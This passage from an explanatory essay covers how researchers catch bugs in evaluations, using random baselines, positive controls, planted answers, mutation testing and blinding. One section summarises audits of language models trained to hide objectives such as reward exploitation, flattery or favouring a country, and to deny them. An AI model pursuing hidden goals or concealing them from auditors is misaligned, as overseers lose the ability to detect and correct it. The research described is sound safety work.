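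A do-nothing agent reveals only false passes. Finding successes that were wrongly marked as failures requires reviewing the failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), reviewers audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and decided whether the agent had failed, the grader had missed a success, or the task was broken. That audit can't find false passes, because its sample contains no passes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) notes that most audits examine the tasks, the grader's decisions or the agent's claims, but that every score also depends on the agent's tools.

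### Detectors that guess

Time-series anomaly detection means finding unusual stretches in a stream of measurements, such as a spacecraft's telemetry. For years, researchers scored detectors with *point adjustment*, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives a reasonable argument for this rule, which is that a single alert can lead a human operator to the entire anomaly.

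But a long stretch is easy to hit by accident. If a detector flags each point at random with probability q, its chance of hitting a stretch of L points is

1 − (1 − q)^L.

Suppose 100,000 points include ten anomalies of 500 points each, and a random detector flags 1% of all points. It has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one point in each anomaly. After adjustment, it has about 4,970 true positives and 950 false positives, for a precision of 0.84, a recall of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.91. Without adjustment, the same flags have an F1 of 0.017. If every anomaly lasted only one point, the two scores would be equal, so a researcher who tested the code on isolated spikes would see no problem.

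According to Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors under point adjustment. Lyu's own random detector reached an F1 of 0.891 on synthetic data. Point adjustment dates from 2018, so the 2022 demonstration came about four years later, although it needs little more than a random number generator.

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Unraveling the "Anomaly" in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that, under this rule, a network with random weights could outscore its trained version on two datasets. Comparing the two networks doesn't show whether the metric, the data or the detector is at fault, but such a result is a good reason not to attribute the score to training.

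Lyu then tested eleven replacement metrics on 250 series from a standard archive, each with one anomaly. A metric failed on a series if a detector with no skill reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With one random attempt, no metric failed on more than 11% of the series. Because researchers often try several random seeds and report the best result, Lyu also gave the random detectors several attempts.

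| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 gives partial credit for flags near an anomaly, and a typical random detector scores 0.68 on it. VUS-ROC depends on how well a detector ranks anomalous points above normal ones. With a single short anomaly, that ranking varies a lot by chance, so the best of many attempts can score very high. VUS-PR depends on precision, and a random detector's precision stays close to the share of points that are anomalous, about 0.3% here.

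A random baseline needs the same advantages as the method being tested. A researcher who reports the best of ten seeds should compare it with the best of ten random runs, not with a single run.

### Random networks and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied the same idea to explanations. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly led a network to classify an image as it did. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. This erased what the network had learned, so maps that depended on that learning should have changed. Maps from plain gradients did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly did. They still traced the outlines of the objects, much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

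The fault was easy to miss because anyone who expects a bird classifier to use the bird's shape will find a map of that shape convincing. But passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is good, since a program that printed new random noise each time would also produce a different map for the randomised network.

A second test used a network trained on images with randomly reassigned labels until it had memorised them. Some methods' saliency maps again looked similar to those of a network trained on the correct labels.

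Shuffling the labels can also test an evaluation. This breaks their connection to the inputs, so accuracy on new data should fall to chance. With four equally common classes and 1,000 test items, chance is about 25%, give or take 2.7 points. A much higher score suggests that test labels are leaking into training.

Whether a label-shuffling test detects a leak depends on how the labels are shuffled. In the gzip comparison, the Filipino dataset's training set contained every test document, so each test document's nearest neighbour is its own copy. If a researcher shuffles only the training labels, that copy gets a random label, accuracy falls to chance, and the test misses the leak. If she instead gives each distinct document a random label before splitting the data, both copies carry the same label, and accuracy stays near 100%, which reveals the leak.

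A researcher can check a grader by shuffling the answer key, so that the grader compares each reply with the answer to another question. Accuracy on open-ended maths should then fall almost to zero, but it will stay at 100% if the grader accepts everything. This check can't expose a parsing script that drops unreadable replies, because dropping them multiplies the true score, and a true score of zero stays at zero.

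More recently, researchers have used random baselines to test *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, corresponds to a concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest.

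| Test | Random part | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gaps should have been much larger if these tests measured whether training had found the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activity but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

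The random baselines did learn something, though. In the loosest version, training could move a feature's direction until its cosine similarity to the random starting direction fell to 0.8, so up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) could come from training. The interpretability scores also come from single runs. Trained dictionaries may still be meaningful, but a high score on these four tests is weak evidence that they are.

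### Inequalities that must hold

Some checks compare two results, so you don't need to know the correct value of either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives a checklist for defences against altered images, and several of its items amount to inequalities. Let A be the robust accuracy under the strongest attack that satisfies the stated conditions.

| Change to the test | What must hold | Reason |
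|---|---|---|
| Add an attack | A(attack) ≤ A(no attack) | The attacker can leave the image alone |
| Raise the limit from ε₁ to ε₂ | A(ε₂) ≤ A(ε₁) | Every earlier change is still allowed |
| Allow more steps | A(100 steps) ≤ A(1 step) | The attacker can keep the best image so far |
| Tailor the attack to the defence | A(tailored) ≤ A(standard) | The attacker can still use the standard attack |
| Allow any distortion | A(ε = 0.5) ≤ accuracy of guessing | The attacker can turn every image grey |

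If measured accuracies violate one of these by more than a trivial amount, the attack has missed altered images that would have fooled the model. You can conclude this without knowing the defence's true accuracy. Carlini notes that Sabre's published accuracy was also higher after 100 attack steps than after one, so its results violated at least three of the five.

An evaluation can satisfy every inequality and still be badly wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence with a published accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 under a small distortion. Tripling the size of the attack's steps reduced accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and repeating the 250-step attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different method, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, brought accuracy to 0%, although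 the remaining images had seemed hard to attack. The numbers fell in the required order at every stage, so the inequalities gave no reason to doubt the published 48%, or even the 7%.

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it. Random testing can't replace this deliberate search for failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have less than a 0.1% chance of including a failure, but an attacker may find one by searching for it.

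### What to look for in an ordinary run

Other checks use information that the harness already has. Liu, who found the errors in HAL's leaderboard, proposes that leaderboards publish four things:

- **The graded fraction.** HAL's entry for the Generalist scaffold would have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".
- **Cost from root spans.** A root span is the outermost record of a model call, so adding up only these records counts each call once. The harness should also print the total from all records divided by this total. A ratio of exactly 2 suggests double counting.
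- **The source of every action.** The log should record whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced each action.
- **The evaluator's version.** Each score should name the versions of the grading code and task data behind it. After a regrade, the maintainers should publish the changes task by task. The regrading program should stop if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run.

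Liu also suggests storing a list of known errors inside each archive, because a notice on a website doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the data.

Each check takes only a few lines of code, but all four are tailored to errors Liu had already found by recomputing scores from the logs, so a different error could pass them all. The graded fraction is probably the most widely useful, since a similar count would also expose the faulty parsing script and the models that never answered BBQ's questions. According to Liu, an earlier audit of 50 research repositories found none that reported failed or skipped runs.

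In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recommends spending an hour or two looking through some of the data, the system's outputs and the evaluation results. Reiter's group tried to reproduce experiments from five papers and found coding errors, reporting errors or similar problems in all five. In one case, two systems had identical scores, which led the group to a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation.

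A tie in the total score is only mild evidence of a bug. If two systems each have a 70% chance of answering any of 1,000 questions correctly, independently of each other, their totals will match about 2% of the time, so some ties are normal on a leaderboard with many similar systems. Identical results on every run are much harder to explain by chance. Zhang and colleagues found that two unrelated models had exactly the same score for every random seed on one ComtradeBench task.

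Identical results are suspicious whatever the researcher hoped to find, so they are a more useful check than most oddities. Reiter also describes a student's simple model that scored a suspicious 100% on a difficult task, probably because it had seen the test data.

### When a bug passes the check

Many sanity checks are expected to return zero, chance or no effect, and a bug can produce the same result. For example, Ferman and Finamor suggest, but have not tested, that if a coding error makes a placebo result statistically insignificant, researchers may decide that the test "worked" and miss a real flaw in the study's assumptions.

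If someone had run a do-nothing agent that exited without triggering HAL's grader, HAL would have stored a zero for every task. Zero looks like the right score for doing nothing, so it would have hidden both the skipped grading and the rule under which such an agent passes 38% of the tasks.

The remedy is to pair each *negative control*, a run that should show no effect, with a *positive control*, a run that must show one. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often a model complies with 500 harmful requests. Her negative control is a program that always refuses. Her positive control could be a program that always prints the same harmful reply, or a model without safety training that complies with every request. The table gives the share of replies that the harness would count as harmful in an idealised case.

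| State of the harness | Always refuses | Always prints a harmful reply | Complies with each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sends empty messages | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grader marks everything harmless | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grader marks everything harmful | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The negative control exposes only the last fault. The fixed harmful reply exposes the grader that marks everything harmless but not the empty messages, because the program ignores its input. The compliant model exposes both of these faults. A positive control therefore has to depend on every part of the harness that the researcher wants to test.

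In the earlier Bayesian example, the researcher gave a 20% chance to a bug that mimics success, and an expected result raised it to 25%. Suppose the compliant model gives the right result with probability 0.95 if the code works and 0.05 if it has the bug. A pass lowers the chance of the bug to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%.

An expected result in the real test then raises it only to about 2%. The program that always refuses would pass equally often with or without this bug, so passing that control would leave the chance at 20%.

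Some researchers already use such pairs. Before testing any metric on real data, Lyu ran two detectors through the harness, one random and one given the right answers. The second scored 0.994 on VUS-ROC. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends rerunning both kinds of test periodically as models and datasets change. A suitable positive control for BBQ would be a program that always picks the stereotyped answer, which should get a bias score of 1.

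For agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues recommend an *oracle solver*, a program that carries out a known correct solution to each task. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. They found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points. A do-nothing agent would not have exposed the problem, because it should fail these tasks whether or not they work.

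Reproducing a published result can also serve as a positive control. Sabre's evaluation included adversarial training, an established defence that should have kept over 90% accuracy on handwritten digits. The paper reported about 30%, which made Sabre's advantage look larger. Carlini cites this as a sign of a faulty baseline.

Even a pair of controls can miss an error that affects only the scores in between. Suppose a researcher gives the parsing script 1,000 wrong answers in the requested format, and then 1,000 correct ones. The script correctly reports 0% and 100%, but neither control exposes the bug because every reply contains the phrase "Final answer".

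## What do tests with a planted answer catch?

A planted answer can expose the parsing bug that both controls missed. The researcher writes 1,000 replies herself: 320 end with the phrase "Final answer" and a correct number, 80 end with the phrase and a wrong number, and 600 stop before reaching the phrase. If replies without the phrase should count as wrong, the correct score is 32%. The script prints 80%, so she knows it has a bug, regardless of what score she expects from a real model.

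This is a *known-answer test*, a run on synthetic data for which the researcher knows the correct output in advance. It has four steps:

1. Choose the true values.
2. Generate data from them, in the same format as the real data.
3. Run the whole pipeline on these data without changing the code.
4. Compare the output with the true values, allowing only for errors that chance would cause.

Step 1 determines which bugs the test can catch. Step 3 has to run on the actual pipeline, because a simplified copy may lack the bug, as the 14-line version of the gzip classifier did.

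### Planting time horizons

Suppose a researcher wants to test code that estimates an agent's 50% time horizon by fitting a logistic curve. She invents twelve tasks that take 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2,048 minutes, and five agents with horizons from one minute to thirty hours. Each agent's odds of success fall by a factor of about 2.7 each time the task length doubles. To keep chance out of the test, she gives the code each agent's exact probability of success on each task instead of a pass rate from a few attempts.

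She then fits the curve twice, first by maximising the log-likelihood and then by maximising 10 × log-likelihood − β², where β is the slope. METR used the second formula by mistake.

| Planted horizon | Fitted without penalty | Fitted with penalty | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 1 min | 45 s | −25% |
| 8 min | 8 min | 7.9 min | −1.5% |
| 45 min | 45 min | 45 min | 0% |
| 4 h 16 min | 4 h 16 min | 4 h 20 min | +1.5% |
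| 30 h | 30 h | 37.9 h | +26% |

If she had planted only the three middle agents, the largest error would have been 1.5%. She could easily have blamed that on rounding and passed the faulty version.

Simulated attempts would make the error even harder to see. With eight random attempts at each task, chance alone typically moves the 45-minute estimate by about a quarter, so one simulated run could hide even the errors at the ends of the table. She would have to average over many runs.

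She would have found the penalty with the mid-range agents if she had also compared the slopes. For the 45-minute agent, the penalised fit makes the odds fall by a factor of 2.4 per doubling and puts the 80% horizon at 15.4 minutes, while the true values are 2.7 and 17.2 minutes. A known-answer test should therefore compare every number the researchers know, not just the headline figure.

The planted values should also extend well beyond the results researchers expect, and some should contradict their hypothesis. If they predict that a new method will beat a baseline, they should plant a pair of equally good systems and a pair in which the baseline is better. Otherwise they can't tell working code from code that always favours the new method. The planted systems should also differ in the same incidental ways as the real ones. For example, two simulated Critics of equal skill, one of which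 wrote very long replies, would have exposed the token cap that produced Otterson's false result.

### Attacks with something to find

Researchers who defend image classifiers especially need planted answers, because they hope the attack finds nothing. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example must exist, then check whether the attack finds one.

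For each test image, they make some copies with changes well inside the attacker's limit and others with changes exactly at the limit. They replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to put the two groups into different classes. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example for the original image. They then run the defence's original attack on this network. They call this the *binarization test* because the new layer has only two classes. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

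Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11 of them. One attack, from the evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. When they froze these statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly. The defence's robust accuracy then fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

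Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the classifier's output away from the predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected an image the classifier had already got wrong. The test couldn't reveal this bug because the altered network classifies every original image correctly. The two labels therefore always match, and the buggy code and the correct code behave the same on every planted case.

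In the other case, the planted examples were too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran an attack that tried random changes, and it succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so passing the test was poor evidence of a strong attack. They recommend starting with a very hard version of the test, making it easier only until the attack passes, and then checking that random changes succeed much less often.

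All 13 defences turned out to have flawed evaluations, so the 11 failures measure how well the test detects such flaws, not how common they are. An attack that fails the test can still break a defence, as the stronger attacks on four of the defences did.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a network uses, usually without a known answer to check against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides one by compiling short programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. One program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" and the next averages the marks, so a sound interpretability tool should identify those two layers.

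These networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero. A tool could do well on them and fail on a real network, or the reverse. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small networks to follow known algorithms. During training, they replaced the activity of one part of the network with its activity on a different input, and rewarded the network for changing its output as the algorithm would. An earlier version of this method let other parts of the network influence the output, so the answer key would have been wrong. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they replaced the activity of those parts.

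Tests on the networks showed a difference between two tools that earlier tests could not separate. ACDC, which finds the important connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients (p ≈ 0.0004). But the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they followed the algorithm perfectly, so the planting may have handicapped Subnetwork Probing. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on networks this simple will also fail on large ones, but that doesn't follow if the small gradients caused the failure.

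Planted answers can also test a metric. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial activity from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), with 16,384 known features, to test the metrics researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this activity and built another whose 4,096 entries were true features with exactly the right activity. At its usual setting, the Spurious Correlation Removal metric scored this perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones.

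Among the trained autoencoders, the same metric had a correlation of 0.65 with one measure of true quality. A researcher who tested it only on ordinary autoencoders would have thought it reasonably sound. When Chanin set the metric to remove 500 entries instead of 10, the correlation became −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. The correlation at the usual setting also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the artificial data, so a verdict on a metric can depend heavily on the test's design.

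### Planted objectives

An audit that finds nothing wrong with a language model is ambiguous in the same way as a failed attack. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find out what was wrong. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

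One model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, and the exercise can't be repeated with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

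With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her model has a behaviour of this kind, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.645) / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8) ≈ 14%.

The best tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

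The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The easiest models had learned it from documents describing it, and the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on them across all the tools. The hardest had learned it from examples and had stronger training against confessing, and the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on them. Tools that examine the network's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. A team that tested these tools only on the easiest models would have recommended them for models on which they reduce the success rate.

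Even the hardest of these models may be easier to audit than one that developed a bad objective during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a network, which may make the behaviour easier to detect. The measured rates are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well the same audit would work on a real case.

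### A fake gravitational wave

Physicists have planted an answer in a much larger pipeline, the search for gravitational waves at the LIGO and Virgo observatories. In 2010, before anyone had detected a gravitational wave directly, a few members of the collaborations had permission to add fake signals by moving the detectors' mirrors, without telling the others (*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, 2011).

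On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like two black holes or neutron stars merging. According to LIGO, analysts calculated that noise would produce such an event about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

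The search had worked, but two of the analysts' conclusions disagreed with the planted values. They had inferred two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the fake signal represented a black hole and a neutron star in another direction. Within hours, the team traced both discrepancies to the software that had created the signal, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error at one detector. A mismatch in a known-answer test shows that the pipeline or the planted answer is wrong, but not which one. If the analysis code had contained the same sign error, the two errors would have cancelled and the location would have looked right.

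In an earlier exercise, the fake signal arrived while the ground was shaking at one of the sites, and a rule for discarding poor data removed it from the final list of events. The 2010 signal couldn't test that rule because it was strong and clean. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the analysts found the earlier signal when they searched the discarded data, where it was the only event that stood out from the noise. But the organisers had revealed the answer by then, so the exercise didn't test how the analysts would have followed up such an event without knowing that it was fake.

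After the first real detections, LIGO injected known signals to check its analysis. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) describes an injection modelled on the first detected wave. Its signal-to-noise ratio at one detector should have been 22.1, but the analysis recovered 16.1. A loud burst of noise at the other detector shortly afterwards accounted for the difference.

### Checking against known results

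A researcher who can't simulate the answer may be able to test her code on a problem with a known solution. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, used this method throughout a project in which Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs and the code. Padhi published a record of the project's errors and states that comparison with an independently known quantity revealed all of them, while inspection revealed none.

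One program for calculating a sequence set a limit too low, which corrupted the terms beyond about n = 104. The earlier terms were correct, so no comparison at small n could have revealed the bug. Padhi found it by checking whether a single recurrence, a rule that links each term to the ones before it, fitted the whole sequence.

Another bug filled a matrix with rounding noise, and the solver then reported that no solution existed, just as it would for a problem that had none. Padhi later made the solvers print the number of candidate solutions before comparing them with the data, which helped distinguish a search that was too small from one that was set up wrongly. Running new tools on solved problems also exposed a library routine that failed on the examples in its own documentation.

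This record is good evidence that comparisons find errors that look plausible when read, but it doesn't show that inspection is useless. Padhi's mathematical training was one university course in multivariable calculus, so an expert might have spotted some of the mistakes by reading. The published list is also a sample of the errors Padhi found, and neither comparison nor inspection shows how many remain.

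### Planting bugs in the code

Known-answer tests can also miss errors. *Mutation testing*, the method behind Otterson's study, can find these gaps if the researcher plants errors, called mutants, in the evaluation code and reruns its tests. If every test still passes with a mutant in place, the tests can't detect that error.

Suppose the researcher corrects her parsing script to count unreadable replies as wrong. She has three tests: 1,000 correct replies, 1,000 wrong ones, and the mixed set with 600 unreadable replies. The table shows the scores that the original and corrected scripts print.

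| Version of the script | All correct | All wrong | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected script | 100% | 0% | 32% |
| Mutant: divides by readable replies only | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Mutant: marks every readable answer correct | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Mutant: ignores minus signs | 100% | 0% | 32% |

Only the mixed set catches the first mutant. None of the three tests catches the last mutant, so the researcher needs a fourth test, in which the right answer is −5 and the reply gives 5.

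Programmers more often measure *coverage*, the share of the code that their tests run. Otterson points out that coverage doesn't show whether a test verified what the code did. The two simplest tests above run the line that does the division, but they can't detect an error in it.

Some mutants don't change the output for any input, so no test can kill them, and somebody has to identify and exclude them. Mutation tools also make small changes to existing lines, so they rarely imitate a misunderstanding of the whole task. And a high kill rate applies only to the code that contains the mutants. Otterson planted them in the projects the models were testing, not in the harness, where the token cap was.

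### When the planted answer misleads

Synthetic data are built on their author's assumptions. The five simulated agents follow a logistic curve exactly, as the code assumes. Suppose the thirty-hour agent also fails a random 2% of the attempts it would otherwise have passed, whatever the task length. It would then succeed half the time on tasks of about 29 hours, but the fit without a penalty gives it a horizon of 46 hours, because the failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve.

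This error is larger than any in the first table, even though it comes from the version of the code that recovered all five planted horizons perfectly. METR found that real models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A researcher should therefore also plant some data that break the statistical model's assumptions, to learn how wrong the answer becomes.

A single planted value can also make bad code look better than good code. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes, for example, a program that estimates an unknown quantity from one noisy measurement. The program combines a *prior*, the range of values that seemed plausible beforehand, with the measurement to give a *posterior*, the updated range. The prior is centred on 0, and both it and the noise have a variance of 1. The true value is 0, but by bad luck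 the measurement is 2.1.

Correct code gives a posterior centred on 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which puts the true value 1.5 standard deviations away. Code that wrongly sets both variances to 10 gives the same centre with a standard deviation of 2.24, so the true value is only half a standard deviation away and the faulty code seems to have done better. (Talts and colleagues print the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, which is a slip, but their point survives the correction.)

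The remedy is to plant many values. In 2006, Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed drawing true values from the prior, generating data from each, running the program, and recording what share of the posterior lies below the true value. If the program is correct, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

That holds for an exact posterior, but most programs represent the posterior by a finite number of random draws. With 100 independent draws, the true value falls below or above all of them about 2% of the time. The recorded share is then exactly 0 or 1, which the method's final step converts to minus or plus infinity. Successive draws are also often correlated, which violates the method's assumption that they are independent, as Gelman acknowledged in a 2017 correction. When Talts and colleagues applied the method to a simple regression in Stan, a statistical program known to be very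 accurate for such problems, the method indicated serious faults that didn't exist.

Their replacement, *simulation-based calibration*, counts how many of L draws lie below the true value. If the program is correct and the draws are independent, every count from 0 to L is equally likely. The check therefore accounts for the finite number of draws. However, a program that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes, because the true value and the draws then come from the same distribution. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) stresses in its subtitle that what the check can detect depends on which quantities the researcher ranks. Ranking the draws by how well they explain the data would expose the program that returns the prior, because the true value would usually explain the data better than a random draw from the prior.

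## Do blinding, second implementations and AI review catch more?

A known-answer test catches only the bugs that its planted data trigger. Researchers can change who checks the code, or what that person knows while checking it, instead of adding more test cases.

### Hiding the result until the code is finished

In *blind analysis*, researchers write and debug their code without seeing the real result. A particle physicist who joined the online discussion of neq1's post explained how this worked in a thesis project. The project measured two numbers, x and y, which describe how certain particles turn into their antiparticles. Theory predicted that both would be below 1% and have opposite signs, so the physicist knew what a believable answer looked like. Whenever the program ran on real data, it added a hidden number to each result before printing it. In outline:

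```
offset = random_number(seed=42)
print(x + offset, "plus or minus", error)
```

The fixed seed gives the same offset b on every run, so the difference between two runs is still correct:

(x₂ + b) − (x₁ + b) = x₂ − x₁.

If an edit moved the printed value from 3% to 1%, the physicist knew the edit mattered, but not whether it had brought the true value closer to the prediction. Runs on simulated data needed no offset, so known-answer tests could continue.

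A committee of colleagues had to give permission before the physicist could remove the blinding offset. The unblinded result agreed with expectations. An examiner asked a question at the thesis defence, and the physicist found a sign error in the code while working out the answer. Correcting it changed the result only slightly. Blinding had kept the physicist from debugging towards the prediction, but it hadn't exposed the bug.

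The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) argued in *Nature* that other sciences should adopt blinding. In a passage quoted by Christensen, they say it ensures that researchers have "all programmes and procedures debugged" before they see the relevant results. The sign error shows that blinding does not guarantee this. They also say that researchers should test how well blinding works, and concede that people have little incentive to adopt a method that may make desirable results harder to get.

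In the earlier model, 73% of the 44 surviving bugs produced results that researchers expected, because researchers checked unexpected results more carefully. Blinded researchers can't tell which results are unexpected, so if they catch the same number of bugs, that share falls to 40%.

However, blinding also removes surprise, which prompted much of the checking. If blinded researchers check everything as casually as they used to check expected results, 80 of the model's 100 bugs survive instead of 44. They should therefore decide in advance how much checking to do before they reveal the result. They also need a rule for checking after the reveal, because their scrutiny becomes selective again if they recheck the code only when the result is surprising.

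### Blinding a benchmark study

When researchers compare two systems, they can hide which is which. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, on blinding in psychology, says that one person, the data manager, must disguise the data while someone else plans the analysis. In a benchmark study, a script could do most of the data manager's work:

1. After both systems have run, the script randomly renames them A and B in every file and log, and stores the key out of the analyst's reach.
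2. The analyst writes and debugs the parser, grader and statistics on the renamed files.
3. She reads a fixed number of raw replies from each arm and compares how many replies the harness parsed, graded and cut off.
4. She freezes the code and opens the key. If she changes the code later, she reports the results before and after the change.

Suppose a parsing bug gives method A a false lead of 14 points. A blinded researcher doesn't know whether A is her own method or the baseline, so a preference for her own method can't lead her to check the result less carefully.

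Even with blinding, the outputs may reveal which system produced them. If the new model writes twice as much or puts its answers in boxes, the analyst will soon guess which one it is. A script could remove these differences, but it might introduce a one-sided error. Blinding is least reliable when the outputs look very different, which is also when one-sided errors are most likely.

A hidden offset also makes errors in benchmark scores harder to spot. If the script adds seven points to every score, a suspicious 0% looks like an ordinary 7%, and the analyst can no longer recognise many impossible values. Somebody else, or an automatic check, should look for such values before the script adds the offset.

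Blinding also helps when people judge individual cases. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a preregistered study of coding agents in which automatic checkers flagged 31 possible defects: 11 in arm A, 6 in arm B and 14 in arm C. On a blind reading, all 31 were false alarms. A reader who knew the arms and hoped that B would win might have dismissed the 6 findings in B and accepted the 11 in A, creating a false difference between the two arms.

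### Writing the program twice

Rerunning a team's released code can show that the files are complete and that nobody mistyped the score. But it reproduces any bug, so the parsing script will print 80.0% for the second model's saved replies every time. A researcher who counts the usable correct answers in all 1,000 replies without the script will get 32%.

Liu found the errors in HAL's leaderboard in this second way, by recomputing scores and costs from raw records, and then recomputed the HAL figures with independently written code. Liu argues that reviewing any one component would probably not have exposed the errors, because each component was sensible on its own and the fault lay in how they worked together. HAL's team had removed duplicate log entries when preparing transcripts for its own analysis, but the code that added up costs still counted them.

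Liu's search covered two leaderboards, took a few days and required no new model calls. Recomputation therefore takes fairly little time and compute if a team has saved its raw records. It can't recover anything the harness didn't record, such as the rest of a reply it cut off.

Two independently written programs can agree and both be wrong. Engineers have studied this problem in *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program from one specification and a majority vote decides the output. The method dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

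*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

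If the versions had failed independently, more than one would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line.

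Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Theirs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had worked for less than a year. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

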